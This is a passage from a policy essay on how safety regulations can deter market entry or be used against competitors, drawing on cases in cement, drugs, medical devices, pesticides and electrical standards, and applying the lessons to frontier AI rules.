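1. Estimate demand and production costs from prices and output, and record how often firms entered, left or expanded in markets with different amounts of capacity.
2. Find the costs of expanding and closing that would make this behaviour more profitable than the alternatives.
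3. Use these results to simulate the future profits of a new plant, then find the entry costs that would make companies enter as rarely as they did.

Suppose a new plant would be worth $50 million to its owner before entry costs. By Ryan's estimates, the chance that a potential entrant could build it for less fell from 9.6% before the amendments to 3.8% afterwards. The average entry cost rose by 22%, from $183 million to $223 million, while production costs did not change significantly.

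Ryan then simulated a typical market with two existing firms and two potential entrants over 200 years. The higher entry cost reduced the number of years with four active firms from 132 to 78 and raised the price by about $1.44 a ton. Customers lost $63 million in present value. The larger incumbent gained $33 million, far more than its permit cost. In a market that started with no firms, profits fell instead, because every firm had to pay the higher entry cost.

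A researcher who studied only existing plants would have counted the permit costs and concluded that incumbents lost, but would have missed the harm to customers from rivals never entering the market. Ryan calculates that such a study would understate the total national loss, which he puts at $810 million or more, by at least $300 million.

The estimated increase in entry cost has a 95% confidence interval of about $2 million to $85 million, so the true figure could be as low as the industry's own $5–10 million. The estimate of the incumbent's gain is also imprecise, with a standard error of $19 million. And because Ryan infers the cost of entry from how rarely firms enter, anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990 would look like an effect of the amendments. Cement imports, for example, nearly doubled between 1990 and 1998, but cement consumption also rose by 28%, which should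 have attracted entrants. The calculation leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, as Ryan stresses, so it cannot show whether the amendments were worth having.

### New medicines after 1962

American drug companies have had to submit new medicines for a safety review since 1938. Under the original law, a drug was automatically approved if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress ended automatic approval. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

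The number of new drugs then fell sharply, as Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, document.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms with at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Sales of new drugs in their first three years | $1,220m | $739m | $727m |
| Four largest drug firms' share of those sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
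| Four largest drug firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law. As Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, he measured how the number of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962 and used this relationship to forecast later years. He then estimated the law's effect as the gap between the forecast and the actual number.

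This gap also includes the effects of everything else that changed after 1962. Thalidomide could have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries during the 1950s. Better toxicology might have led companies to run more tests voluntarily, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman had tested the related idea that the law kept out only ineffective drugs, and found that experts rated fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962.

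Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate these explanations, because a shortage of discoveries would affect both countries. Research spending per new drug rose in both, but by more in the United States. Grabowski and Vernon estimate that regulation alone roughly doubled the American cost per new drug. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the entire fall.

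Smaller companies seem to have borne most of the decline. The figures in the table imply that early sales of the four largest firms' new drugs rose from about $293 million to $354 million between the first and last periods, while other firms' early sales fell by 60%, from $927 million to $373 million. Thomas likewise concluded in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that the FDA's rules severely reduced smaller firms' research productivity, and that the largest firms gained sales from the weaker competition.

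The simple counts exaggerate the change, because when there are fewer new drugs, fewer firms will have one, even if the law burdens every firm equally. The four largest firms also didn't increase their share of all drug sales. Their share of new-drug sales jumped only in the last period, which fits development times of 8 to 10 years but could also reflect a few very successful drugs.

Large companies also had the advantage of being able to sell abroad while they waited for American approval. In 1960–62, only about a tenth of the American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain reached the American market later or not at all. By 1972–74, almost two-thirds did. A small company could license its drug to a foreign seller, but Grabowski and Vernon point out that arranging this was costly.

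*Peltzman Revisited* examines a change that made approval easier. It reports that entry increased significantly and prices fell after the United States reduced barriers to generic drugs in 2017. Its model suggests that easier entry for generics discourages the invention of new drugs, but that customers gain more from lower prices than they lose from having fewer new drugs.

### Medical devices in lighter classes

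The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, usually need clinical evidence, and winning approval costs them an average of $75 million. For Class II, they generally have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, at an average cost of $24 million. Makers of Class I devices generally only register their facilities. (The cost figures come from a survey of mostly young companies.)

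The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a more lightly regulated class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) examined 12 types that moved from Class III to II, such as soft contact lenses, and a larger group that moved from II to I, such as ventilator tubing. Rogers compared them with similar devices that did not move at the time. If new products rise from 1 to 4 a year for a device that moved and from 1 to 3 a year for its comparison, the estimated effect of moving is 1 additional new product a year.

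After a device type moved from Class III to Class II, entry by firms that had never submitted a device to the FDA rose by 600%, but from a low base. The average device type had attracted 0.07 such firms a year, or one every 14 years, and this rose to about one every two years. Entry by firms that already made other devices also rose, from 0.28 to 1.66 a year, so newcomers' share of all entry rose only from about 20% to 23%.

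Small and inexperienced firms gained more on other measures. Firms with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their device submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. The smallest third of listed companies had the largest increases in patents after both kinds of move. After moves from Class II to I, patent records show 72% more entry by new firms and no significant change among existing ones.

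Some of these estimates changed considerably between versions of the study. Rogers's 2023 brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported a tenfold increase in entry by new firms after devices moved from Class III to II, and a 40% fall in the price of procedures using those devices. The 2025 version uses different price data and finds no price change for those devices. It finds a 32% fall after moves from Class II to I, or 14% if human experts instead of a language model match devices to procedures.

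The safety results are the most relevant to AI and the hardest to interpret. The table gives yearly reports per device type. Asterisks mark estimates that are significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Average before the move | Change against matched devices | Change against devices with similar uses | Change against devices moved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations, III to II | 0.25 | +2.97* | +3.07 | +2.86 |
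| Deaths, III to II | 0.08 | +0.89 | +1.08 | +0.33 |
| Hospitalizations, II to I | 0.14 | −1.77* | −1.12* | −3.39 |
| Deaths, II to I | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

Rogers concludes that severe events did not increase after moves from Class III to II, because the changes were not consistently significant. That conclusion is too reassuring, since all three comparisons show about three more hospitalizations a year and two are just less precise. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the study, stated that hospitalizations rose while deaths did not change. Some of the increase may reflect wider use of the devices rather than greater danger. Rogers could not check this, because only 3 of the 12 device types matched procedures in the insurance data.

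Moves from Class II to Class I appear to have improved safety, with an estimated reduction of 1.77 hospitalizations. Because the average was only 0.14, this must mean that reports rose by less than they did for the comparison devices. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, points out that the FDA's database expanded during the study, adding reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, not long before many of the moves. Differences between devices in the early, sparse records may therefore be a poor guide to what would have happened later. However, Rogers found a similar improvement for the 15 device types where reports could be divided by the number of procedures.

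Rogers attributes the improvement to legal liability. FDA clearance of a Class II device gave its maker some protection from lawsuits, which the maker lost when the device moved to Class I. Larger companies, which have more to lose in court, improved safety the most. In 2015 the FDA moved another group of devices whose makers had already lost this protection, and safety did not change. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, since they might otherwise go bankrupt instead of paying damages.

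A device's age also matters. Rogers estimates that moving a device to a lighter class stops making it more dangerous once it has been on the market for about 30 years (Class III to II) or 63 years (Class II to I). These thresholds are rough, but the pattern makes sense because by then doctors and engineers know how a device tends to fail. The FDA also chose to reclassify devices it already considered relatively safe. The study therefore supports lighter rules for old, well-understood products, but offers little support for exempting anyone from testing a new AI model whose capabilities are still unknown.

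### The cost of going first

Approval rules can also burden the first company in a market more than those that follow. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than the next one. The delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The study covered 1977 to 2007, according to an earlier abstract.

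Stern found that a device's technical novelty explained little of the delay. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes the main cause as uncertainty about what evidence to collect and how to judge it. When the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, later approvals took about 40% less time. The first company had in effect done the work of establishing the procedure, and its competitors benefited.

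Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs, where companies that moved early got approval faster. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes Stern describing drugs as "a relatively homogeneous category of products", with decades of regulation behind them. Frontier AI is closer to devices, since evaluators are still deciding how to test it. An AI incumbent whose model is the first to undergo a new kind of test may therefore bear a greater burden than later entrants, provided the regulator publishes what it learns.

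That doesn't make a slow process good for small firms. According to the Smith School, financially constrained companies were 25–52% less common among the first entrants than among followers. Large companies may be better at inventing new kinds of device, but we would also expect this pattern if small firms could not afford to wait. Clear guidance would shorten the wait for followers and give small firms less reason to avoid going first.

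### Share prices, websites and word counts

Share prices offer a quicker test of who gains from a rule. If investors expect a rule to hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself, the company's shares should rise when they hear the news. Maloney and McCormick (1982) used this method and found that American textile companies gained from limits on cotton dust and that smelter owners gained from air-pollution rules. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) re-examined the cotton-dust limits and concluded that they had cost the textile companies money.

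Such disagreements are hard to settle because news of a rule arrives gradually, through proposals, hearings, final texts and court rulings, and share prices respond only to the part that surprises investors. Suppose investors expect a rule to cost a company $100 million, but the final text will cost it only $60 million. The shares rise on the day of publication, although the rule still makes the company worse off. A researcher who looks only at that day would record a gain, while one who also counts the earlier falls would record a loss. The smelter result is easier to explain if the rules made new smelters harder to build, as the 1990 amendments did for cement plants.

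The nearest digital case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. After the law took effect, websites used fewer suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became more concentrated, although the overall change had faded by the end of the year. Websites may have kept the big suppliers partly because they trusted them to comply. If so, a rule can favour incumbents by making customers cautious, even when small firms can afford to comply. A hospital choosing between AI developers might favour a large one for the same reason.

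Economists may also have picked industries where the effects were likely to be large. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2018) covers American industries from 1998 to 2015 and measures regulation by counting restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules. A 10% increase in restrictions was associated with about 0.5% fewer firms under 500 employees and no significant change in the number of larger firms. Restrictions grew by an average of 3.8% a year, which would imply a yearly loss of about 0.2% of small firms. But a word count does not distinguish a trivial form from a ruinous test, so a small average effect is compatible with a few rules that do great damage.

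### Rules against rare disasters

These methods work best for frequent events. Even with 27 regional markets and almost two decades of data, Ryan had only 19 new plants to study. A similar study of the few frontier AI developers would be far less precise.

Measuring the benefit of such a law is harder still. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 50 and a rule halves it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 82% without the rule and 90% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the rule worked, while its effects on prices and entry might already be visible. A before-and-after study would probably find harm and no benefit, even if the rule were excellent.

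Researchers can study lesser incidents instead, but Fiedler's criticism applies more strongly to AI. Laws such as California's SB 53 start requiring companies to report incidents at the same time as they impose the duties meant to prevent them, so reports may rise just because companies have started to file them. Voluntary reports from before the law would make a poor baseline. Fewer minor incidents also would not prove that a catastrophe had become less likely, since the two may have different causes.

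Testing can also be valuable when no accident follows. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared European and American rules for medical devices and found signs that the stricter American requirements produce valuable learning, though they also delay entry and make it more expensive. Counting entrants measures the effect on entry but not the value of this learning.

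A before-and-after study can estimate how large a safety rule's benefit must be to outweigh its harm to competition. If an AI safety rule did $810 million of such harm, Ryan's lower estimate for cement, it would be worth having if it reduced the total chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than about 1 in 120. Whether it does so depends on what the models can do and how well the required safeguards work, which has to be determined by testing the models.

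## Case histories: safety rules used to keep competitors out

Court records and government inquiries can show how a company used a safety rule against its rivals, which statistics on market entry rarely do. But lawyers and officials usually investigate a rule because they suspect abuse, so these cases cannot show how common abuse is.

### Refusing to sell samples

Thalidomide, the sedative behind the 1962 drug law, now treats a blood cancer, but it can still cause severe birth defects. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a "risk evaluation and mitigation strategy" (REMS) for drugs with such serious risks. Some of these programmes only provide leaflets for patients, while others limit who can prescribe or dispense the drug. *Generic Drug Development* (2019), a report by GAO, the federal audit office, counts 74 active programmes in March 2019. In 35 of them, companies could supply the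 drug only to specially certified pharmacies, clinics or hospitals.

These programmes can prevent a lot of harm. On the Health Affairs health-policy podcast *A Health Podyssey* (2025), Jennifer Kao of UCLA cites research on isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. In that research, pregnancy was 70–80% less common among patients taking isotretinoin under a strict programme than among those taking comparable drugs.

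The programmes also gave brand-name companies a way to obstruct generic copies. A generic maker has to show that its copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient in the same time as the original, so it needs samples of the original, which it usually buys from a wholesaler. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018) explains that a wholesaler could break the terms of a restricted programme by selling to a company that the programme did not authorize. The generic maker then had to ask its future competitor for samples. The law prohibited brand-name companies from using a programme to block or delay a generic, but did not require them to sell samples.

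Actelion said that the restrictions on bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, prevented it from supplying generic makers. Amneal, a generic maker, asked for samples of a restricted drug in December 2013. It eventually signed a supply agreement, but still had no samples when its lawyer testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 2016.

From 2016 to 2018, the FDA sent 12 letters to brand-name companies confirming that selling samples would not violate the programme. Three of the four generic makers that GAO interviewed said the letters did not help, because the brand-name company could still refuse. The FTC had brought no antitrust cases over withheld samples by October 2019.

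Companies did not need a safety programme to withhold samples. In February 2019 the FDA published a list of 54 drugs that generic makers had complained they could not get, and only 25 of them had distribution limits under a REMS. These programmes gave companies a respectable reason for refusing, but abolishing them would have left much of the problem in place and removed the protection for patients.

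### Stalling a shared safety system

A generic maker that had samples could still be delayed, because the law also required it to join the brand-name company in a single safety system, so that doctors and pharmacists would not have to register twice for the same drug. The companies had to agree on how to split the costs, protect confidential information and handle legal liability. Until they did, the FDA generally could not approve the generic, so the brand-name company benefited from any delay in reaching agreement.

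Zelnick Kaufman (2016), Amneal's lawyer, called this a common ploy to delay generics that were otherwise ready for approval. Some companies also patented their safety systems. Kao reports that one in five drugs with a REMS had such patents, and that Celgene sued a would-be competitor for infringing its patents on the safety system for thalidomide. The competitor later dropped its application.

Brand-name companies replied that these negotiations were slow because they concerned serious risks and complicated legal questions. That is partly true, and some negotiations succeeded. GAO counted ten shared systems, but in three of them the generic makers had to set up a separate system after talks with the brand-name company failed. The FDA could waive the requirement in such cases, but regarded this as a last resort. Pink Sheet's *Shared REMS* reports that in 2018 the FDA proposed that talks take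 no more than five months and suggested that it might grant a waiver if they took longer.

The shared system had a sensible purpose, but the law gave one party a veto and an incentive to use it. Sharing arrangements in some other industries have worked better.

### What the delays cost

A study sponsored by the generic drug industry estimated that misused distribution limits cost $5.4 billion a year, of which the federal government bore a third, or $1.8 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, arrived at a much lower figure. CBO's *H.R. 965, the CREATES Act of 2019* (2019) estimates that a bill to stop these tactics would reduce the federal deficit by $3.9 billion over about a decade, and by at most $637 million in any one year.

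The industry study estimated all the harm, while CBO estimated only what the bill would recover for the federal budget. The generic makers, unlike CBO, also had a reason to find a high figure.

Kao and colleagues found that the first generic version of a drug took about 2.9 years (25%) longer to win approval if the drug had a REMS, after adjusting for disease, patents, market size and year of approval. Kao calls this a likely upper bound because the drugs may differ in other ways. Riskier drugs may be harder to copy, and some of the delay would come from honest negotiation. CBO expected some generics to arrive one to two years sooner under a Senate bill with similar provisions, according to an analysis quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

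### The CREATES Act

Congress passed the CREATES Act in December 2019. It lets generic makers sue for samples and gives the FDA more freedom to approve a separate safety system. Coleman, in *The CREATES Act and Covered Product Authorizations*, sets out how a company gets samples of a drug with restricted distribution:

1. The generic maker sends the FDA its testing plans. If the FDA finds the safety protections comparable to those in the drug's own programme, it issues an authorization within 120 days.
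2. The generic maker sends the authorization to the brand-name company with a request to buy samples.
3. The brand-name company has 31 days to deliver enough of the drug for testing, at no more than the wholesale list price and without extra conditions.

This takes about five months if everyone meets the deadlines. A brand-name company that misses them can defend itself in court by showing that it had no supply of the drug, that the generic maker could have bought it from an unrestricted wholesaler, or that the generic maker ignored a timely offer. The Act takes the safety decision away from the brand-name company, which profits from refusing to sell. The company cannot simply argue that the sale would be unsafe, because the FDA has already decided that question.

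If a company delayed without a legitimate business reason, a court can also order it to pay the generic maker up to its entire revenue from the drug during the delay. If a drug earns $600 million a year and its maker withholds samples for six months past the deadline, the maximum award is $300 million. Delay is no longer profitable for a company that expects a court to award the full amount.

Some critics thought forced sales would endanger patients. Worthy (2016), in *Don't sell out safety*, objected that an earlier bill gave the FDA only 60 days to review a request and authorized the sale automatically if the agency missed the deadline. CREATES doubled the review period and made the sale depend on the FDA's approval. Cox (2024), in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, argues that the Act's one-sided provisions and disproportionate penalties are unconstitutional.

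The evidence on its effects is encouraging but limited. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA had by then issued 60 authorizations and refused only two. The generic maker Teva sued Amicus Therapeutics over samples of a drug for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and dropped the case once Amicus agreed to supply them. Swan (2024) describes another dispute, in which the drug maker Eisai refused a request because it doubted that the company asking intended to develop a competing product.

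An authorization does not guarantee that a sample will be delivered, however, and an approved generic may be years away. A lack of lawsuits could mean that brand-name companies now comply or that generic makers find suing too expensive. The FDA has also taken down its public list of complaints, explaining in its *Access to Product Samples* that the list had served its purpose. The list was the easiest way to check whether refusals have become less common. Kao still considers the Act's effect unclear.

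### Last-minute petitions

Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from some action. These petitions let outsiders warn the agency about a danger it may have missed, but brand-name drug companies have also used them to ask for extra tests or warnings just before the FDA approves a generic. Petitions that could delay a generic arrived most often within six months of its approval.

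A company can combine the two tactics. Reckitt Benckiser, the maker of the addiction drug Suboxone, allegedly refused to cooperate on a shared safety system. In September 2012 it also petitioned the FDA to hold back generic tablets, citing the danger that children might swallow them. The FDA denied the petition in February 2013 and approved two generics the same day. Reckitt later paid $50 million to settle FTC charges over its efforts to delay generic competition.

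A petition can be profitable even if the FDA rejects it. If a drug earns $2 million a day in profit and a petition costs $500,000 to prepare, a six-hour delay covers the cost.

Congress restricted the practice in 2007. The FDA can no longer delay a generic because of a petition unless it finds that the delay is necessary to protect public health. It also has to answer within a fixed time, originally 180 days and now 150. FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* gives the outcomes of the 265 petitions that it resolved under these rules by September 2023:

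| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 189 | 71% |
| Partly denied, partly granted | 58 | 22% |
| Granted | 10 | 4% |
| Withdrawn | 8 | 3% |

The law professor Michael Carrier found a higher denial rate. Becker's Hospital Review reports his figures for 2011–2015, when brand-name companies filed 92% of the petitions and the FDA denied more than nine in ten. The FDA's table shows that it fully denied 69% in those years, or 93% including partial denials, so the difference may come from how mixed decisions are classified.

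A denied petition may still have been filed honestly. RAPS notes that by 2013 the FDA had found at least seven cases in which delaying a generic was necessary to protect the public. Banning such petitions would have removed a useful source of warnings.

The 2007 limits did not immediately reduce the number of petitions. The FDA resolved 28 in fiscal year 2017, more than in any earlier year. In 2019 it announced that it would refer petitions to the FTC if their main purpose was delay. It received only four in fiscal year 2023, and none delayed an approval. The FDA thinks its announcement may have contributed to the decline, although the number had already fallen sharply before the announcement.

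The deadline was meant to prevent abuse, but it also gives priority to petitions from interested companies. The FDA has to put petitions about pending generics ahead of other work, including petitions that raise safety concerns about drugs already on sale.

### Stricter rules for new plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new factories and power stations to meet national emission standards. Amendments in 1977 added a demanding permit review before construction. Owners of older plants escaped most of these requirements unless they made major changes to the plants. Lawmakers had a reasonable argument for this exemption, since it is usually cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one. They also expected the old plants to close before long.

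But the exemption made old plants more valuable. Suppose an old power plant produces electricity for $50 per megawatt-hour and emits 10 tons of a pollutant a day. A new plant would produce it for $45 and emit 6 tons, or for $55 and emit 1 ton with pollution controls. Without any rule, the owner would replace the old plant and emissions would fall to 6 tons. If only new plants needed controls, the owner would keep the old one and emissions would stay at 10 tons. If the old plant also needed controls, which would raise its cost to $65, the owner would build the new one with controls and emissions would fall to 1 ton.

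In a 1993 study of American electric utilities, the economists Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue estimated that regulating new plants more strictly than old ones had raised the average age of equipment by about three years, or roughly a quarter. In the cement industry, Ryan found that higher entry costs kept out new plants and benefited a large incumbent.

Some supporters may have wanted this effect. The economist Peter Pashigian found in 1985 that members of Congress from northern cities were the strongest supporters of extra limits on new plants in areas with clean air. Those areas were mostly in the South and West, where industry was growing at the North's expense.

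Congress partly corrected the problem for power stations in 1990, when it created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide. Old and new stations both had to hold a permit for every ton they emitted. Old stations received most of theirs free, but their owners could sell any permits they did not use, so polluting from an old station now cost its owner money. Congress also held back a small share of the permits for auction, so that a new company could buy some even if every incumbent refused to sell.

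### DuPont and the ozone layer

In the 1980s DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), making about a quarter of the world's supply. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone layer. DuPont had opposed restrictions for years, but in 1986 it began to support an international limit. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production, and in 1988 DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs altogether.

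DuPont had good commercial reasons to change its mind. CFCs provided only about 2% of its sales and were a cheap commodity that many companies could make. The substitutes were harder to develop and sold for several times the price, and DuPont was well placed to produce them. But customers would not switch to a more expensive product while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on regulation.

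Distrusting the Montreal Protocol because of who gained from it would have been a mistake. Production of CFCs has almost ended, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

DuPont gained from making CFCs scarce, and would have gained just as much if they had been harmless. Its profit was therefore not evidence for or against the danger, which atmospheric scientists had to establish by measurement. The timing of its support for a phase-out mainly showed that substitutes had become feasible, which was a reason to think the phase-out would be affordable.

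The gain did point to a flaw in how the United States phased out CFCs. The government gave existing manufacturers production rights based on their 1986 output, so they stood to make billions of dollars as supply shrank and prices rose. Congress responded by taxing CFCs, starting at $1.37 a pound in 1990. The tax took much of the windfall and encouraged customers to switch to substitutes, without weakening protection of the ozone layer.

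DuPont's interests only partly matched the public's. Many of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. A company selling a substitute has little reason to disclose the substitute's defects, so regulators should test it as carefully as the product it replaces.

### Packing a standards vote

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing a new type of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside walls. Plastic was cheaper to install than steel and less likely to cause short circuits. The steel industry argued that plastic would give off toxic fumes in a fire, but an expert panel had already approved the proposal.

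Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to defeat a proposal to allow plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code. They recruited 230 new members to the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, and paid for them to attend the meeting where it would vote. The recruits included sales agents and employees from unrelated divisions. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them where to sit and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

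Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued. A jury found that the steel companies had followed the association's rules but subverted its process. It put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The next edition of the code, in 1984, allowed the plastic conduit in buildings of up to three storeys.

Allied Tube argued that its campaign was lobbying, because governments would adopt the code. American antitrust law broadly protects lobbying, largely because people have a right to petition their government. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. In the Pennington coal case of 1965, it held that companies may jointly lobby officials even if they intend to eliminate competition. It did not extend that protection to a private agreement between companies and a union to impose high wages on other employers.

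The Supreme Court ruled against Allied Tube in 1988, by seven votes to two. It held that companies with an economic interest do not have this immunity when they exercise decision-making power in a private association of market participants. They can still present accurate evidence and argue hard for their position. The two dissenters feared that the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from helping to write safety standards.

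The ruling left lobbying of governments protected. The main exception is a "sham". In 1993 the court defined a sham lawsuit as one that no reasonable litigant could expect to win, brought to hurt a competitor through the process itself. Hviid and Olczak list such litigation among the ways to raise a rival's fixed costs, and note that courts are reluctant to restrict it because everyone has a right to be heard.

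Antitrust law is little help against a safety statute that harms competition. An AI company that persuades a legislature to impose expensive tests on its rivals has almost certainly done nothing illegal, whatever its motives, so legislators have to prevent the harm when they write the rule.

### Four levers

The companies in these cases gained their advantage through four levers, and AI rules could create each of them.

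| Lever | Case | What weakened it | Possible equivalent in AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of an input | Drug samples | FDA authorization, right to sue | Access to an incumbent's model, test data or evaluators |
| Control of timing | Shared safety systems, citizen petitions | Waivers, deadlines, limits on delay | Objections that hold up a rival's release |
| Exemption of what already exists | Old power stations | Permits for old and new plants alike | Lighter duties for models already on sale |
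| Votes in a standards body | Plastic conduit | Antitrust liability | Technical standards that developers' employees write |

The EU code's "safe reference model" clause combines control of an input with an exemption for what already exists, because a newcomer without an assessed model of its own needs an incumbent's parameters to use the clause. A regulator or independent evaluator could compare the newcomer's model with the incumbent's and tell the newcomer only whether its model qualifies, much as the FDA now judges whether a generic maker's tests are safe. Forcing the incumbent to hand over its parameters would be a poor remedy, because stolen or leaked parameters are one of the dangers the code is meant to prevent.

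Standards bodies may matter more as the rules become more detailed. The AI Act will let developers show that they comply by following European technical standards, once these exist. A large developer can send several engineers to years of meetings, while a company with 20 employees may not be able to spare one. The resulting standard could therefore resemble what the large developers already do, even if no one packs a vote.

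## Case histories: shared safety data and scaled fees

A generic drug maker that had to share a safety system with a brand-name rival could wait years for the rival to agree to terms. American pesticide law instead lets a newcomer use a rival's safety studies first and settle the price later. The EU's chemicals law, American drug fees and joint ventures between banks are also attempts to keep a safety standard while making its fixed cost easier to bear.

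### Citing a rival's pesticide studies

The Environmental Protection Agency has to register every pesticide before it goes on sale. EPA has put the average cost of testing one for food or feed crops at about $9.9 million. Just, in *The Welfare Economics of Sharing Fixed Costs of Product Safety Regulation*, gives figures as high as $30–50 million. Repeating the tests on a copy of an existing pesticide would cost a similar amount and teach the agency almost nothing. The law therefore lets a later applicant cite the first company's studies. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021) and the statute set out the steps:

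1. For 10 years after EPA first registers a new active ingredient, nobody else can rely on the original company's studies without its permission.
2. After that, another company can cite them if it offers to pay. The duty to pay ends 15 years after the original company submitted the study, and from then on anyone can cite it free.
3. EPA can approve the newcomer's product before the two companies have agreed on a price.
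4. If they have no agreement 90 days after the offer, either can start binding arbitration. A court can overturn the result only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.
5. A newcomer that refuses to take part or to pay loses its registration. An original company that refuses to take part loses its right to payment.

Suppose a company submits its studies in 2000 and EPA registers the pesticide in 2002. The company's exclusive use ends in 2012, and its right to payment ends in 2015. If EPA demands a further study in 2014 to keep the pesticide on the market, that study has no exclusive period, but its owner can claim payment until 2029.

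The newcomer does not need a copy of the studies, because EPA already has one. This makes sharing simpler, but a company without a copy can't use the studies to register its product abroad, as Just points out.

### Monsanto's challenge

An earlier 1972 version of the scheme hardly worked because it exempted trade secrets. Courts agreed with the original companies that safety data could qualify, so EPA could use little of the data it held. Congress closed this loophole in 1978, and Monsanto sued. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its safety data, and the trial court agreed that the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense".

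In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the data could be property, which the government may not take without compensation. Whether the government had taken the data depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted them. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after the 1978 law took effect, because it knew the terms and chose to seek a registration anyway. It also had no claim for data submitted before October 1972, when the government had made no promise about them. Between those dates, however, the government had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. If the government used those data for a rival's application and arbitration did not fully cover Monsanto's loss, the government would owe Monsanto the difference.

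The court also held that removing a barrier to entry is a legitimate public purpose, even though competing companies benefit most directly. A government can therefore share safety data cheaply if it announces the terms before companies submit anything, but it may have to compensate them if it promises secrecy and later shares the data anyway.

Monsanto kept investing despite the sharing, and the court noted that it had continued to expand its research and submit data after 1978. But Monsanto is only one large company, and the 10-year exclusive period presumably helped.

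### The quarrel over price

Congress never said how to calculate the payment. EPA was responsible for settling disputes until 1978, and an EPA official told a House subcommittee, "We frankly don't know how to do it." Arbitration was a compromise that the large manufacturers worked out with groups representing later applicants, according to *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that upheld it.

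The first arbitrators to rule under the new system set a very high price. PPG had cited Stauffer's studies of butylate, a weedkiller for maize. The studies had cost $2.93 million, and the arbitrators ordered PPG to pay half of that, plus 15 cents for every pound of butylate it sold over ten years, because citing the studies had let PPG enter the market about five years sooner. Coil (1986), in *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, puts the royalty at about $14 million, which means PPG would have paid in total more than five times what the studies cost.

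Coil argues that a price based on the value of early entry rebuilds the barrier that Congress meant to remove, because entering early would cost a newcomer about as much as waiting and doing the tests itself. The Justice Department had warned in 1977 that the payments could put data "out of reach of small competing manufacturers". But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), refused to overturn the award on this ground. In 1978 Congress had deleted the words "reasonable" and "for producing the test data" from the compensation clause, and the court concluded that Congress had deliberately left the formula to the arbitrators.

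A royalty is also a variable cost, so it probably raises the market price, but a newcomer with few sales pays little. A lump sum is a fixed cost, which may deter the newcomer from entering.

Companies that agree to share only the cost of the studies can still disagree about how to divide it. Suppose the studies cost $20 million and a newcomer expects to win 5% of a $60 million market, with a profit margin of 10%. It would earn $300,000 a year. An equal two-way split would cost it $10 million, or 33 years of profit, while a split by market share would cost it $1 million, or a little over three years of profit.

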